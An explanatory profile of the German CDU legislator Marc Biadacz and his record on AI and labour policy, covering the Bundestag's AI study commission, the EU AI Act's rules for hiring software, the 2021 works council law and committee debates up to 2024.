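# Marc Biadacz on AI, work and regulation in the German Bundestag

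## Marc Biadacz's career and the rules he has worked on

Marc Biadacz (born 1979) is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). He has sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, since October 2017, representing Böblingen, a district near Stuttgart with a large car industry. He speaks on labour and social policy for the CDU/CSU group, which the CDU forms with its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union.

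Biadacz has worked on labour policy in all three of his Bundestag terms, and this has shaped his record on artificial intelligence. He also sat on the Bundestag's study commission on AI from 2018 to 2020 and on its Digital Committee in the next term. The AI questions closest to labour policy concern employees and applicants: whether employers may use software to sort job applications or watch people at work, who has to be told, and whether the workforce can object.

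### Career and offices

Biadacz studied social and political science at the University of Stuttgart and earned a Magister Artium, a degree comparable to a master's. In *Ein Jahr Schwarz-Rote Bundesregierung* (2026), a newsletter to constituents, he recalled working at the Mercedes-Benz plant in Sindelfingen during university holidays. He put the plant's current workforce at about 31,500, which makes it one of the district's largest employers.

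The speaker's biography for Freelance Unlocked's *Politisches Panel zu Scheinselbstständigkeit und der Zukunft von Freelancing in Deutschland*, a panel on bogus self-employment and freelance work, lists four jobs Biadacz held before entering parliament. He was a project manager at the Mercedes-Benz subsidiary MBtech, chief of staff to the mayor of Sindelfingen, and head of public relations at the Stuttgart firm Straub & Linardatos. He was then an executive vice president until 2017 at Bonial, a company in the Axel Springer media group that puts retailers' advertising leaflets online.

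The voters of Böblingen elected him to the Bundestag in September of that year and re-elected him in 2021 and 2025. He holds the constituency's direct seat, not a party-list seat, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Abgeordnetenbiografie von Marc Biadacz* (2026) lists the constituency as number 260.

In his first term (2017–2021), Biadacz sat on the Committee on Labour and Social Affairs (the Labour Committee), the Petitions Committee, which handles citizens' complaints and requests, and the AI study commission. He has also served as his parliamentary group's rapporteur on migrant workers, the member who follows that subject for the others.

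In his second term (2021–2025), with the CDU in opposition, he also became a full member of the Digital Committee and led the CDU/CSU members in the Labour Committee. This second post is apparently that of *Obmann*, the member who settles agendas and hearings with the other groups' representatives. English-language pages translate it misleadingly. *Skilled labour immigration is crucial to secure our economic prosperity*, an interview for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, introduces him as "Chairman of the CDU/CSU parliamentary group in the Committee", but he chaired neither the committee nor the group.

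Since 2025, with the CDU back in government, Biadacz has been speaker of the group's working group on labour and social affairs, his most senior office so far. By his own account, the CDU/CSU members confirmed him in spring 2026 with 97.34 percent of the vote.

His current role in digital policy is less clear. The political jobs site Politjobs, in its profile *Office of Parliamentary member Marc Biadacz, MdB*, lists digitalisation as a continuing focus but his seat on the Digital Committee as a past one. His newsletters of March and May 2026 describe meetings of the labour working group at length but mention no work in the committee that now covers digital affairs and the modernisation of the state. This suggests that he does not have a full seat on that committee in the current term, though he could still be a substitute member.

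### How a member of the Bundestag shapes policy

Most of the detailed work on a German law happens in committee. After a first debate in the full chamber, the Bundestag sends a bill to one lead committee and usually to several others that advise it. The lead committee can question outside experts at a public hearing. It then recommends that the chamber accept, amend or reject the bill. The final votes generally follow that recommendation because the governing groups hold the majority in both the committee and the chamber.

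Each parliamentary group prepares its position beforehand. The CDU/CSU group does this in working groups that largely match the committees. A speaker leads each working group, and rapporteurs handle individual subjects. Table.Briefings' *Berichterstatterlisten nach Arbeitsgruppen*, a set of the CDU/CSU group's internal lists from 2025, names 23 working groups, including separate ones for labour and digital affairs.

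Under this division, several members cover subjects that involve AI. Thomas Pauls is listed for AI in health care, Stephan Mayer for data protection law, Benedikt Büdenbender for digital farming and Carsten Müller for digital questions in the legal working group. Other members also cover subjects close to Biadacz's own. Labour migration also has a rapporteur in the interior working group, further training belongs to the education working group, and the labour ministry's budget has a rapporteur among the budget specialists. A CDU/CSU statement on AI may therefore come from any of a dozen people, and we can learn little about Biadacz from it unless he drafted it, spoke for it or signed it himself.

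Most of a speaker's influence is hard to trace. He runs the working group's meetings, decides with its members what to press for, and has access to ministers. Chancellor Friedrich Merz attended one of the meetings in spring 2026. Earlier that year, the group discussed working hours, welfare payments and faster procedures for skilled immigrants with Gitta Connemann, the government's commissioner for small and medium-sized firms, as Biadacz reported in *Mutige Reformen, um Deutschland nach vorne zu bringen!* (2026). The parliamentary group's deputy chairs rank above the speakers, and each is responsible for several fields. The deputy chair for labour is Carsten Linnemann.

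The Bundestag publishes plenary speeches word for word. Parliamentary groups receive speaking time roughly in proportion to their size and allocate it themselves, so a member normally speaks on his own subject and supports the group's position. Personal differences show up in small departures from that position, and a member's choice between "our" and "my" is often the best available clue to what he wants himself. When the Bundestag first debated a reform of the disability equality law in 2026, Biadacz supported the bill. In his newsletter he described removing the barriers in existing federal buildings by 2045 as "our" aim, and moving much faster in the years up to 2035 as "my" proposal.

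A motion asks the Bundestag to take a position or to call on the government to act, and only a whole parliamentary group, or five percent of all members, can table one. The same threshold applies to bills from within parliament and to the *Kleine Anfrage*, a list of written questions that the government has to answer. In January 2025, for example, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion tabled *119 Fragen zur Amtszeit des Bundesministers für Arbeit und Soziales* (2025), 119 questions comparing the labour minister's record in office with the promises in the coalition agreement. These questions were in the name of the entire group, but a single member can also submit a few written questions each month under their own name.

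The parties in a German coalition agree to vote together, so their parliamentary groups seldom introduce anything their partner has not accepted. Most important bills come from the ministries, and the Social Democrats (SPD), the CDU's coalition partner, run the labour ministry.

A draft labour law from November 2026 suggests that being the larger coalition partner's speaker on a subject is not enough to get a favoured reform into the first draft. At a conference of the digital industry association Bitkom that spring, Biadacz had called a modern working time law central and argued for replacing the daily limit on working hours with a weekly one. The coalition's party leaders agreed on a package of reforms in July, and the draft to carry it out came from Alexander Schweitzer, labour minister since October. *Kritik an Schweitzers Reformplänen für Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), in the Pforzheimer Zeitung,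 reports that the draft's working time provisions cover Sunday and holiday work in public libraries, bakeries and pastry shops. The article does not mention a general switch to a weekly limit. Steffen Kampeter, head of the employers' federation, welcomed the draft but pressed for further changes to the working time law. The cabinet is due to take up the draft in December, before the Bundestag does.

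### The AI Act's risk levels

The most important rules on AI come from the European Union. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024, though its duties start to apply in stages. As a regulation, it binds companies directly, without needing a German law. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states negotiated the text. The Bundestag could only debate it and adopt opinions, which the German constitution obliges the government to take into account in Brussels. National law mainly deals with enforcement, which in Germany falls chiefly to the Federal Network Agency.

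The Act takes what its drafters called a risk-based approach, in which duties depend on the danger a use of AI poses and hardly at all on the technique inside the software. It is usually described as having four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons; using biometric data to deduce that a person belongs to a trade union | Nobody may sell or use such a system |
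| High-risk | Sorting job applications; evaluating workers; safety parts of certain machines | Strict duties for the provider and for the organisation using it |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content |
| Minimal | Spam filters; most games | No special duties at this level |

The levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews applicants and scores their answers is a high-risk system, and the applicants must also be told that they are talking to a machine.

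Employment is one of eight areas in which the Act's third annex lists high-risk uses. The entry covers software for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers systems that help decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. A shift planner that gives the best shifts to the fastest workers would be covered, but one that uses only opening hours and the number of staff probably would not.

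Suppose an engineering firm receives 400 applications for a post and buys a program that ranks them. The Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks like converting CVs into a common format. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. Ranking applicants by their likely performance is clearly profiling, so the program is high-risk.

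Most of the work then falls on the provider, the company that develops the program and sells it under its own name. Before the sale it must:

- identify the foreseeable risks to applicants, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the product is in use;
- check that the training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination;
- write technical documentation and instructions that state how accurate the program is and where its limits lie;
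- build it so that it logs its operation and so that a person can understand, override or stop it.

The provider must also assess whether the program meets these requirements, declare that it does, attach the CE mark familiar from toys and electrical goods, and enter the program in an EU database. No outside body has to examine employment software before it reaches the market, so much depends on the provider's honesty and on how closely the authorities check afterwards. Once the program is on sale, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents.

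The engineering firm is a "deployer" under the Act, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. It must follow the instructions, use input data that suit the system's purpose, and have the ranking supervised by people with the training and authority to overrule it. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it suspects a risk to applicants' rights, it must stop using the program and inform the provider and the authorities. The firm must tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. If it rejects someone based on the ranking, that person can demand a clear explanation of how the ranking affected the decision. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must also inform the employees concerned and their representatives.

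A company can be fined up to €15 million or three percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of these duties. For prohibited practices, the maximum is €35 million or seven percent.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, did not fit this scheme because the same model can write a birthday poem or assess an applicant. The Act therefore sets separate duties for their developers, who must document the model, give information to firms that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single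 arithmetic steps). The European Commission supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most uses.

Together, the two sets of rules create a problem for employers. If the engineering firm sets up a general chatbot, rather than a special program, to rank its 400 applicants, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose that the seller may never have intended. The Act then treats the firm itself as the provider, with the full list of duties above, which few personnel departments could meet.

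### Works councils and co-determination

German law adds a second layer of protection, much older than the AI Act. In any private establishment with at least five permanent employees of voting age, the staff may elect a works council to represent them to the employer, though many smaller firms have none. On some matters the employer need only inform or consult the council, but on others the council has a right of co-determination, which means the employer cannot act without its agreement. If the two sides fail to agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Co-determination covers technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance, and the courts have interpreted this broadly enough to include much ordinary office software. Guidelines for selecting applicants also need the council's consent, so the employer may have to negotiate the criteria used in a ranking program.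 The AI Act itself gives employees' representatives only a right to information on these matters, but it expressly lets member states keep rules that favour workers more. Germans use the same word, *Mitbestimmung*, for employees' seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, which is a separate matter. The change to co-determination that the Pforzheimer Zeitung reports from Schweitzer's draft concerns those seats. It is meant to curb misuse of the legal form of the European company (SE). According to the draft, five out of six large SEs do not give employees half of the seats.

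## The study commission on AI and the world of work, 2018–2021

Biadacz had been in parliament for eight months when the Bundestag set up the AI study commission on 28 June 2018. In a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*), members of parliament and outside experts study a large subject together and give the Bundestag a report with non-binding recommendations. The commission does not draft or amend bills. The CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP and Left groups jointly proposed the AI commission. Biadacz does not appear among the speakers on the proposal in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 42. Sitzung* (2018).

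### Mandate and members

The CDU/CSU and the SPD governed together then, as they do now, and had agreed on the commission in May. The CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the organisation of the CSU's members in the Bundestag, published their resolution. The two parliamentary groups wanted answers to technical, legal, political and ethical questions about AI. The first question they listed was how to hold a balanced debate that emphasised the opportunities in particular. A debate that emphasises the opportunities is hard to keep balanced, and the parties later disagreed about how much weight the opportunities should get.

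The commission first met on 27 September 2018, according to the SPD parliamentary group's press release *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). It had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts, including professors, start-up founders, theologians and a trade unionist. Daniela Kolbe (SPD) chaired it. Some of its meetings were partly open to the public. For example, the Bundestag's agenda *11. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) lists a public discussion of AI and ethics, opening with a talk on justice and discrimination.

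Six project groups did most of the detailed work, on the economy, the state, health, work, mobility and the media. Each of the six parliamentary groups in the Bundestag chaired one. René Röspel (SPD) led Project group 4, on "AI and work, education, research".

The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (12 June 2020) lists Biadacz as a full member of Project group 4, but he may not have been a full member of the commission itself. It lists 32 members of parliament as full members of at least one project group, while the commission had only 19 seats for members of parliament. At least 13 of the 32, possibly including Biadacz, must therefore have had a lesser status, presumably that of deputy.

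The cabinet adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018, two months after the commission's first meeting and without waiting for its advice. The strategy provided €3 billion for the years up to 2025, which the government raised to €5 billion when it updated the strategy in December 2020. The strategy also led to an AI observatory at the labour ministry, which was meant to spot the effects of AI on work early.

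### What Project group 4 found

Project group 4 worked from October 2019 to July 2020. The Bundestag published the group's summary, dated 7 September 2020, which gives the majority view and leaves dissents to the final report. We therefore cannot treat any recommendation in it as Biadacz's own.

Few German firms had much experience with AI at the time. In 2020, 6 percent used it, and 22 percent said they were testing it or planning to. Both figures predate ChatGPT by about two years. The group concluded that nobody yet had a reliable picture of how AI was affecting work.

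The group noted that earlier waves of automation had not caused large net job losses, because new jobs more than made up for the ones that disappeared, although work shifted between fields and the requirements changed. It argued that this might not happen again, because AI could take over parts of cognitive work, which had so far resisted automation fairly well, and growth elsewhere might not cover the losses. It thought some fields could suddenly lose jobs while others lacked skilled workers. For example, a bank might lay off clerks while a hospital could not find nurses.

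The group also thought that technology that helps workers can easily become a way to control them. Data glasses that show a warehouse worker the next shelf save a lot of searching, but they can also set the pace, record every delay and make the worker's own knowledge of the warehouse worthless. Sascha Stowasser, an expert on the science of work, told the group that existing health and safety law was sufficient for AI, but that some technical rules needed updating for devices such as data glasses and smartwatches.

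The members only had time to begin discussing how AI would affect the social insurance systems, and they suggested that another body take up the subject.

### What it recommended

The group argued that AI changes too fast and has too many uses for parliament to foresee every problem and write a rule for it. It said parliament should set the basic framework and enable others to work out the details. The group favoured technical standards, independent certificates and a voluntary ethics code for business, similar to Germany's corporate governance code.

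The commission was more definite about personnel decisions, which it wanted people to keep making. Employers should not feed their software data that a person cannot deliberately control. This would presumably rule out scoring an applicant's involuntary facial movements. Providers and users of hiring software should make sure the data are good and the system does not discriminate. The people concerned should learn that an employer uses such software, what it is for and what logic it follows. Much of this resembles the duties that the AI Act later created for hiring software.

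For works councils, the group started from a peculiarity of learning systems, which is that they go on changing after the firm has installed them. An agreement from the day of installation may describe a rather different program a year later. Co-determination should therefore cover the whole life of a system. In particular, employees and their representatives should:

- help to shape a system from the definition of its aims through to its further development;
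- have a say, and a right to make their own proposals, on further training;
- influence the amount and intensity of work that results from working with the machine;
- have easy access to outside experts, at the expense of the employer or the state.

The group wanted employers to pay for any training their own business needed. It wanted public programmes to support everyone else, whether or not they had a job, with more attention to older people and those with few qualifications. It also proposed an online platform where anyone could find and sign up for courses on AI.

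To prepare for job losses, it recommended more research and regular monitoring of individual industries with business associations, unions and institutes. It also recommended that public offices use staff freed up by AI first to strengthen understaffed departments and give better advice, and that cutting posts not be the main aim.

### Where the parties disagreed

The commission published its final report of about 800 pages, printed paper 19/23700, on 28 October 2020. Röspel and Lothar Schröder, a trade unionist and one of the experts in Project group 4, selected the passages most useful to unions. Schröder and Röspel (2020) count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups, and 71 dissenting opinions in the report with six replies to them.

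The governing parties disagreed most sharply about regulation and data, and did so again when the Bundestag debated the report on 5 November (*Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung*, 2020). Nadine Schön (CDU) argued against very fine risk classes. Because AI depends on large amounts of data, she also wanted to replace data minimisation, the principle of collecting as little data as possible, with a principle of handling data carefully. Her group had argued for a more open data policy in a dissenting opinion. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre (SPD) defended several levels of regulation, because an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon do not carry the same risk. She was surprised by proposals in some dissenting opinions to drop data minimisation, which she regarded as a protection for people. The dispute affects how much an employer may record about staff to train a program.

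Both sides could find support for their positions in the common text. The commission recommended limiting requirements to high-risk applications so that AI in general would not come under suspicion. It also wanted Germany to push for uniform European rules. The summary of Project group 4 suggests adapting a risk-level model for use in firms, but according to a footnote, such levels were controversial in the group.

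The CDU/CSU and the SPD differed at least in emphasis on co-determination. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), Röspel named co-determination, transparency and training as his party's instruments and said the SPD's task had been to protect employees' interests. The CDU member Andreas Steier, who sat in Project group 4 with Biadacz, listed on his website what he considered its important points: school curricula, teacher training, training in firms and research on the labour market. He left out everything about works councils. His selection is weak evidence of opposition to co-determination, but it suggests that the CDU/CSU thought of AI at work mainly as a question of skills, while the SPD also saw it as a question of power within the firm.

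Schröder was satisfied with most of the outcome. He checked the report against 21 demands of his service workers' union, ver.di, and found full agreement on 15, partial agreement on four and none on two. The 15 included early involvement of employees and support for works councils. He saw only partial agreement on a special data protection law for employees and on a legal right to lifelong training. The two demands without agreement were state-funded part-time work for people in training and protection for whistleblowers. Schröder had helped to write the report, so his assessment is hardly neutral, but he had no obvious reason to flatter the CDU/CSU.

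The AfD voted for the report, although its speaker Peter Felser called it only the lowest common denominator and complained about Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology. The Left abstained. Hansjörg Durz (CSU) said the abstention didn't do justice to the work of all the groups, and reminded the Left that it had fully participated in the search for compromises. Jan Korte of the Left called out that people could surely have their own opinion.

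### Biadacz's speech on the final report

Biadacz spoke last in that debate. His group's main representative on AI was Ronja Kemmer (CDU), who had led its members in the commission. The group's chairman had since made her its AI commissioner. Biadacz approached the subject from a labour policy perspective.

He called AI the key issue for keeping Germany and Europe among the leading places for innovation in the face of hard international competition. He said doctors were already using it to save lives by evaluating images faster and making better diagnoses, and that in further training it could tailor lessons to each learner. The most concrete proposal in the speech was MILLA, a CDU/CSU project for an online learning platform that was also to use AI. It was similar to the platform that Project group 4 had recommended.

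On jobs, he spoke for himself rather than for his group. "For me as a labour market politician", he said, AI was a huge opportunity, because it allowed people to reshape jobs and create a great many new ones, both in high-tech industry and for people without a degree. He conceded that some jobs would disappear. He gave no figures or reasons for expecting so many new jobs. Project group 4 had been more cautious and had asked whether new jobs could make up for the loss of cognitive work at all.

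He thought parliament had to bring people along as work changed, and that nobody should feel left behind. AI, in his view, had to serve people as a tool. He said parliament and society should settle the ethical limits together through debate, but he did not say where he would draw them.

Biadacz said twice that people were at the centre. Kolbe and Steier used almost the same words, and the phrase was already in the resolution of May 2018, so we can infer little about his own position from it. It is more significant that he did not mention works councils, employee data or software for choosing applicants, even though Kolbe had opened the debate by pointing labour politicians to the report's proposals on co-determination. But 15 speakers shared an hour, and leaving these topics out of a speech of a few minutes does not prove that he opposed the proposals.

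The replies to Biadacz were about the Left's abstention, not work. He had repeated the complaint about it and said that voting yes or no was part of democracy. Korte called this a trauma. Jessica Tatti, who had sat in Project group 4 for the Left, answered that she had a different understanding of democracy. When Biadacz returned to the abstention near the end, she told him that everyone had noticed by now. The Bundestag took note of the report without a vote because the groups had already voted in the commission.

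### The works council law of 2021

Half a year later, the coalition turned a small part of these ideas into law. On 21 May 2021 the Bundestag passed the *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*, which the labour minister, Hubertus Heil (SPD), had proposed to modernise works councils. It took effect that June. The CDU/CSU supported it as part of the governing majority, but this does not show what Biadacz thought of its AI clauses.

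Suppose a logistics firm with 200 employees wants to plan its shifts with AI. The program forecasts the number of orders, estimates from past shifts how fast each person works, and assigns the shifts. The firm has to tell its works council about the plan in good time and discuss the consequences for the staff. Works councils already had this right for new working methods, and the 2021 law made clear that it covers the use of AI.

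The council then has to judge a program that its members probably do not understand. Before 2021, it had to show that it needed an outside expert, and the employer could dispute this. Now the law treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides must still agree on the person, the subject and the fee, which the employer pays.

A third clause would apply if the firm also let the program draw up criteria for transferring people to another site. The council has the same rights over such selection guidelines when AI draws them up, so the firm could not avoid those rights by saying that no manager wrote the criteria.

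The council's strongest rights in this example are older than the law. It had long had co-determination over monitoring technology and over the start and end of working hours. The textile employers' association Südwesttextil tells its members in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that any AI system even theoretically able to monitor staff falls under co-determination. But it notes that the labour court in Hamburg denied a works council a say where employees used ChatGPT through private accounts. The logistics firm would have needed its council's agreement in 2020 as well, though since 2021 the council has been better able to understand what it is agreeing to.

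Compared with what Project group 4 had wanted, the law was a modest step:

| Recommendation of Project group 4 | What the law of 2021 changed |
|---|---|
| Influence over a system from its aims to its further development | Clearer right to information and discussion at the planning stage; no new veto |
| A say and a right of initiative on further training | Either side can call in the conciliation board, which mediates but cannot impose a result |
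| Influence on workload | No new right |
| Easy access to outside experts | The council no longer has to prove that it needs one for AI |

The law also left "AI" undefined, so a firm and its works council can still argue over whether a simple planning program counts. In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the DGB, Germany's trade union confederation, was still calling for new and clear rules on AI, including on co-determination, and its chair, Yasmin Fahimi, said that firms often introduce the technology badly.

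## In opposition: the EU AI Act and the Digital Committee, 2021–2025

The CDU/CSU lost the election of September 2021, and the SPD, the Greens and the FDP formed a government. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act five months before the election, so the CDU/CSU spent nearly all of the negotiations in opposition. Ministers from the governing parties represented Germany in Brussels. The CDU/CSU could press them with motions, letters and questions, but it lacked the majority to pass its own proposals.

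Biadacz could follow the subject from both the Digital Committee and the Labour Committee. Ronja Kemmer and Reinhard Brandl spoke for the CDU/CSU in the debates on the AI Act described below. Biadacz's questions were about the labour ministry.

### The motion of July 2023

By the summer of 2023, the EU governments and the European Parliament had each settled their version of the AI Act and had to agree on a single text. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a motion of 4 July, set out what the group wanted Germany to press for. It was the group's second motion on the Act, after one in September 2022. Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt signed it for the whole group.

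The group was most worried about foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. It cited figures showing that 73 percent of them came from the United States and 15 percent from China, and feared that Europe would end up merely buying them. It also blamed the government's internal disputes. Two ministries were jointly responsible for the AI Act, while a third was supposed to negotiate in Brussels.

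Its first major demand was a narrower definition of AI, centred on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. Both versions of the Act also included logic- and knowledge-based systems, in which people write down expert knowledge and a program draws conclusions from it. The group feared that this would impose new duties on conventional software already in use. The final Act did not adopt the narrower definition. It defines AI mainly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its recitals, the explanatory part of the text, include logic- and knowledge-based approaches. But the recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a payroll program that adds a bonus after ten years of service should fall outside the definition.

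The industry association KI Bundesverband (2024) shared the group's criticism of the definition, but warned that the failure of the whole Act might do more damage because companies would face months of uncertainty.

The group's second demand was uniform enforcement across the EU. It did not want Germany to harm its own companies through strict interpretation or fragmented supervision, as it thought had partly happened with data protection. But it also opposed large new authorities in Brussels. Tabea Rößner (Greens), who chaired the Digital Committee, called this inconsistent. She had a point, because 27 countries can easily interpret the same rule differently without a strong central authority. Under the Act, a board of representatives from the member states coordinates the national authorities. The Commission planned an AI Office with a staff of about 100 for its own supervision of general-purpose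 models.

Third, the group wanted documentation duties for foundation models to apply only to very large developers named on a list. It took this idea from the EU's Digital Services Act, which has special rules for the largest online platforms. The final AI Act makes a similar division, and the Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk. But the division applies only to the heavier duties, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. Smaller developers must also document their models, with some relief for open-source ones. The Act also kept the copyright duties, which the group had wanted removed.

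Finally, it called for an early review so that the rules could keep up with the technology. Under the Act, the Commission checks every year whether the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses need changing. It can also adjust the computing threshold for the largest models without a new law. The first full evaluation, however, is not due until August 2029, five years after the Act took effect.

Several smaller demands concerned work, training and data:

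| What the CDU/CSU group wanted | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Take targeted job advertising off the high-risk list | It stayed on the list |
| Count educational software as high-risk only if it decides on admission | The list also includes software that evaluates learning results or monitors students during tests |
| Make it easier to use personal data for developing AI | Narrow exceptions, for example for detecting and correcting bias |
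| Drop the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Required mainly of public bodies, providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers |
| Drop environmental harm as a criterion for high risk | Dropped; health, safety and fundamental rights remain |

The demand on job advertising is closest to Biadacz's field. Suppose an engineering firm lets a program decide who sees its vacancy online. If mostly men have clicked on similar advertisements, the program may show this one mainly to men. Many qualified women then never apply, and even a fair ranking of the applications can't correct that. Anke Domscheit-Berg (Left) objected in the Digital Committee that such systems had already shown risks of discrimination in practice.

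The group argued that employers needed room for new ways of selecting staff by their current skills, especially when recruiting abroad. It described the entry on job advertising as a tightening of the rules, although the Commission's first draft had already listed job advertising. It did not ask to remove software that sorts applications or evaluates candidates from the list. Labour migration is one of Biadacz's subjects, so he may well have agreed with the argument about recruiting abroad, but the motion does not show who contributed it.

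The group also wanted to avoid double regulation in industries that already had their own rules, such as medical devices. This was a reasonable concern. An expert at a Science Media Center press briefing (2024) said the Act still did not fit well with existing rules for medical devices, banking and insurance.

### The debate of October 2023

The Bundestag debated the motion and one from the AfD for nearly 70 minutes on 13 October 2023. According to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), Kemmer called the government's record in the negotiations disappointing. She said that well-known AI companies had threatened to leave if the Act went too far, and that start-ups and smaller firms had no large legal departments to deal with the bureaucracy.

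The governing parties defended the risk-based approach. Parsa Marvi (SPD) named disinformation, discrimination and the spread of sensitive personal information as risks of generative AI. Rößner called demands for deregulation "anachronistic" and argued that common standards give companies legal certainty and a level playing field. Petra Sitte (Left), by contrast, thought the draft was too lax and left loopholes for large technology companies. She said ChatGPT had given false and misleading answers about the state elections in Hesse and Bavaria.

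Maximilian Funke-Kaiser (FDP) attacked the CDU/CSU most sharply. He said it had missed the development of generative AI, and that the AI strategies it had helped write did not even mention the technology. Barbara Benkstein (AfD), who also feared an overcomplicated law, asked why the CDU/CSU had not carried out its ideas while in government.

Funke-Kaiser's charge was only partly fair. The strategy and its update dated from 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known. The SPD, now his party's coalition partner, had governed with the CDU/CSU at the time. The Commission had not foreseen the change either, and its first draft of the AI Act had no rules for large language models. Still, the CDU/CSU had not prepared in office for generative AI, which it now called the field with the greatest potential for innovation.

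Biadacz did not speak on the motion. He spoke that day on migration and social benefits.

### The vote in committee

The Digital Committee took up the motion on 15 November. By then the government had moved closer to the CDU/CSU on foundation models. Brandl, who presented the motion, referred to press reports that Germany and France were resisting stricter rules for these models. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, said the government wanted to treat the development of a model separately from its use. Under this approach, developers would mainly have to be transparent, while the Act's core rules would govern how people used the model.

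This won the motion no votes from the coalition. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records that Armand Zorn (SPD) said the motion did not go far enough. Rößner said it lacked any mention of biometric mass surveillance. Maximilian Mordhorst (FDP) agreed with much of it on competitiveness but thought it neglected civil rights, and he objected to making personal data more widely available for AI without safeguards. The SPD, Greens, FDP and Left voted to recommend rejection, the CDU/CSU voted against that recommendation, and the AfD abstained. Biadacz took no part in the discussion, but he spoke on the next item.

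### Biadacz's questions to the labour ministry

That item was the *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft*, the labour ministry's think tank on digital work. Its head, Ana Dujić, had four minutes to report on it, and each group then had three minutes for questions and answers.

Dujić described a training programme for companies and works councils, with a studio in Munich, another due to open in Stuttgart in January, and a van for firms elsewhere. The ministry planned to reach about 2,300 companies by the end of 2024. She said that fewer than 15 percent of small and medium-sized firms used AI. She also announced a law on employee data, which the ministry was preparing with the interior ministry. The law was meant to protect workers' personal rights while companies made more use of data.

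Biadacz began by saying that he had visited the think tank when the ministry founded it in 2018, and that two of the people in charge then, Julia Borggräfe and Björn Böhning, had since left. He believed that the ministry had dissolved the department in 2022 and then set it up again. He asked Dujić what had happened since the reorganisation and what her department was now working on.

Dujić replied that nobody had dissolved the think tank. Hubertus Heil, the labour minister, had turned it into a full department that could also draft laws. Besides working on the employee data law, the department was taking part in the AI Act negotiations and leading the German work on an EU directive about platform work, such as jobs people get through delivery apps. It was also responsible for bringing digital technology, including AI, into the about 19 authorities of the labour and social administration.

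With about 20 seconds left, Biadacz said that this sounded like a big *Wasserkopf* (literally "water head"), a German expression for a top-heavy bureaucracy. He hoped that the department was still working in an "agile and digital" way and asked whether it was achieving the good results that everyone was waiting for. Dujić said it was. She added that she had only three teams, all in one large room, and no *Wasserkopf*. She invited the members to visit, and Biadacz asked the chair to accept.

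He was checking whether a ministry run by another party was using its staff well, a normal task for the opposition. He didn't ask what the employee data law should permit or how the AI Act should protect workers, but Zorn had just raised both subjects and there was little time to go over them again. The exchange shows that Biadacz had followed the department for years and wanted it to be lean and produce visible results, but not what he thought of the law it was preparing.

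Mordhorst later asked Dujić whether she saw more opportunities or more risks in AI at work. She said more opportunities, and that her department expected many jobs to change but their total number to grow. Biadacz had made a similar prediction in 2020. An SPD-led ministry now shared his optimism about jobs, though his party and the SPD still differed over regulation.

### How far Germany could go beyond the AI Act

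Zorn had asked Dujić about an "opening clause" for labour law. The government had supported it throughout the negotiations, and it became Article 2(11) of the Act. The clause allows member states to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. They may also encourage or allow collective agreements that do so.

Kilian Groß, who worked on AI policy at the Commission, explained the clause's limit at the Digital Committee's hearing on 15 May 2024 (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024). A country may regulate how people use an AI system, but it may not add requirements for selling it, because that would divide the European market. Germany could therefore require an employer to assess the effects on staff before using a program that ranks applicants, but it couldn't require the program's developer to pass an extra German test before selling it.

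The committee had sent the experts a joint list of questions from all the groups. One question assumed that Germany should use this leeway to strengthen workers' rights and asked how. In his written answer, Robert Kilian (2024), a board member of KI Bundesverband, started from the point that the Act is essentially a product safety law. This may explain why working conditions need separate rules, or it may be a reason to leave them out of the German law that puts the Act into practice.

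Oliver Suchy of the DGB, the trade union confederation, made the case for using the leeway. He spoke of a necessity, because the effects of AI at work depend on how a firm uses it. Image recognition on a production line calls for different rules than software in the personnel department. In his experience, employers often consulted the staff only once they had already made the decisions. He wanted three things:

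- a mandatory assessment, together with the staff, of what the employer wants to optimise or automate and how this affects jobs, workload, training and monitoring;
- co-determination that starts before the introduction of a system and continues as it learns;
- a separate law on employee data.

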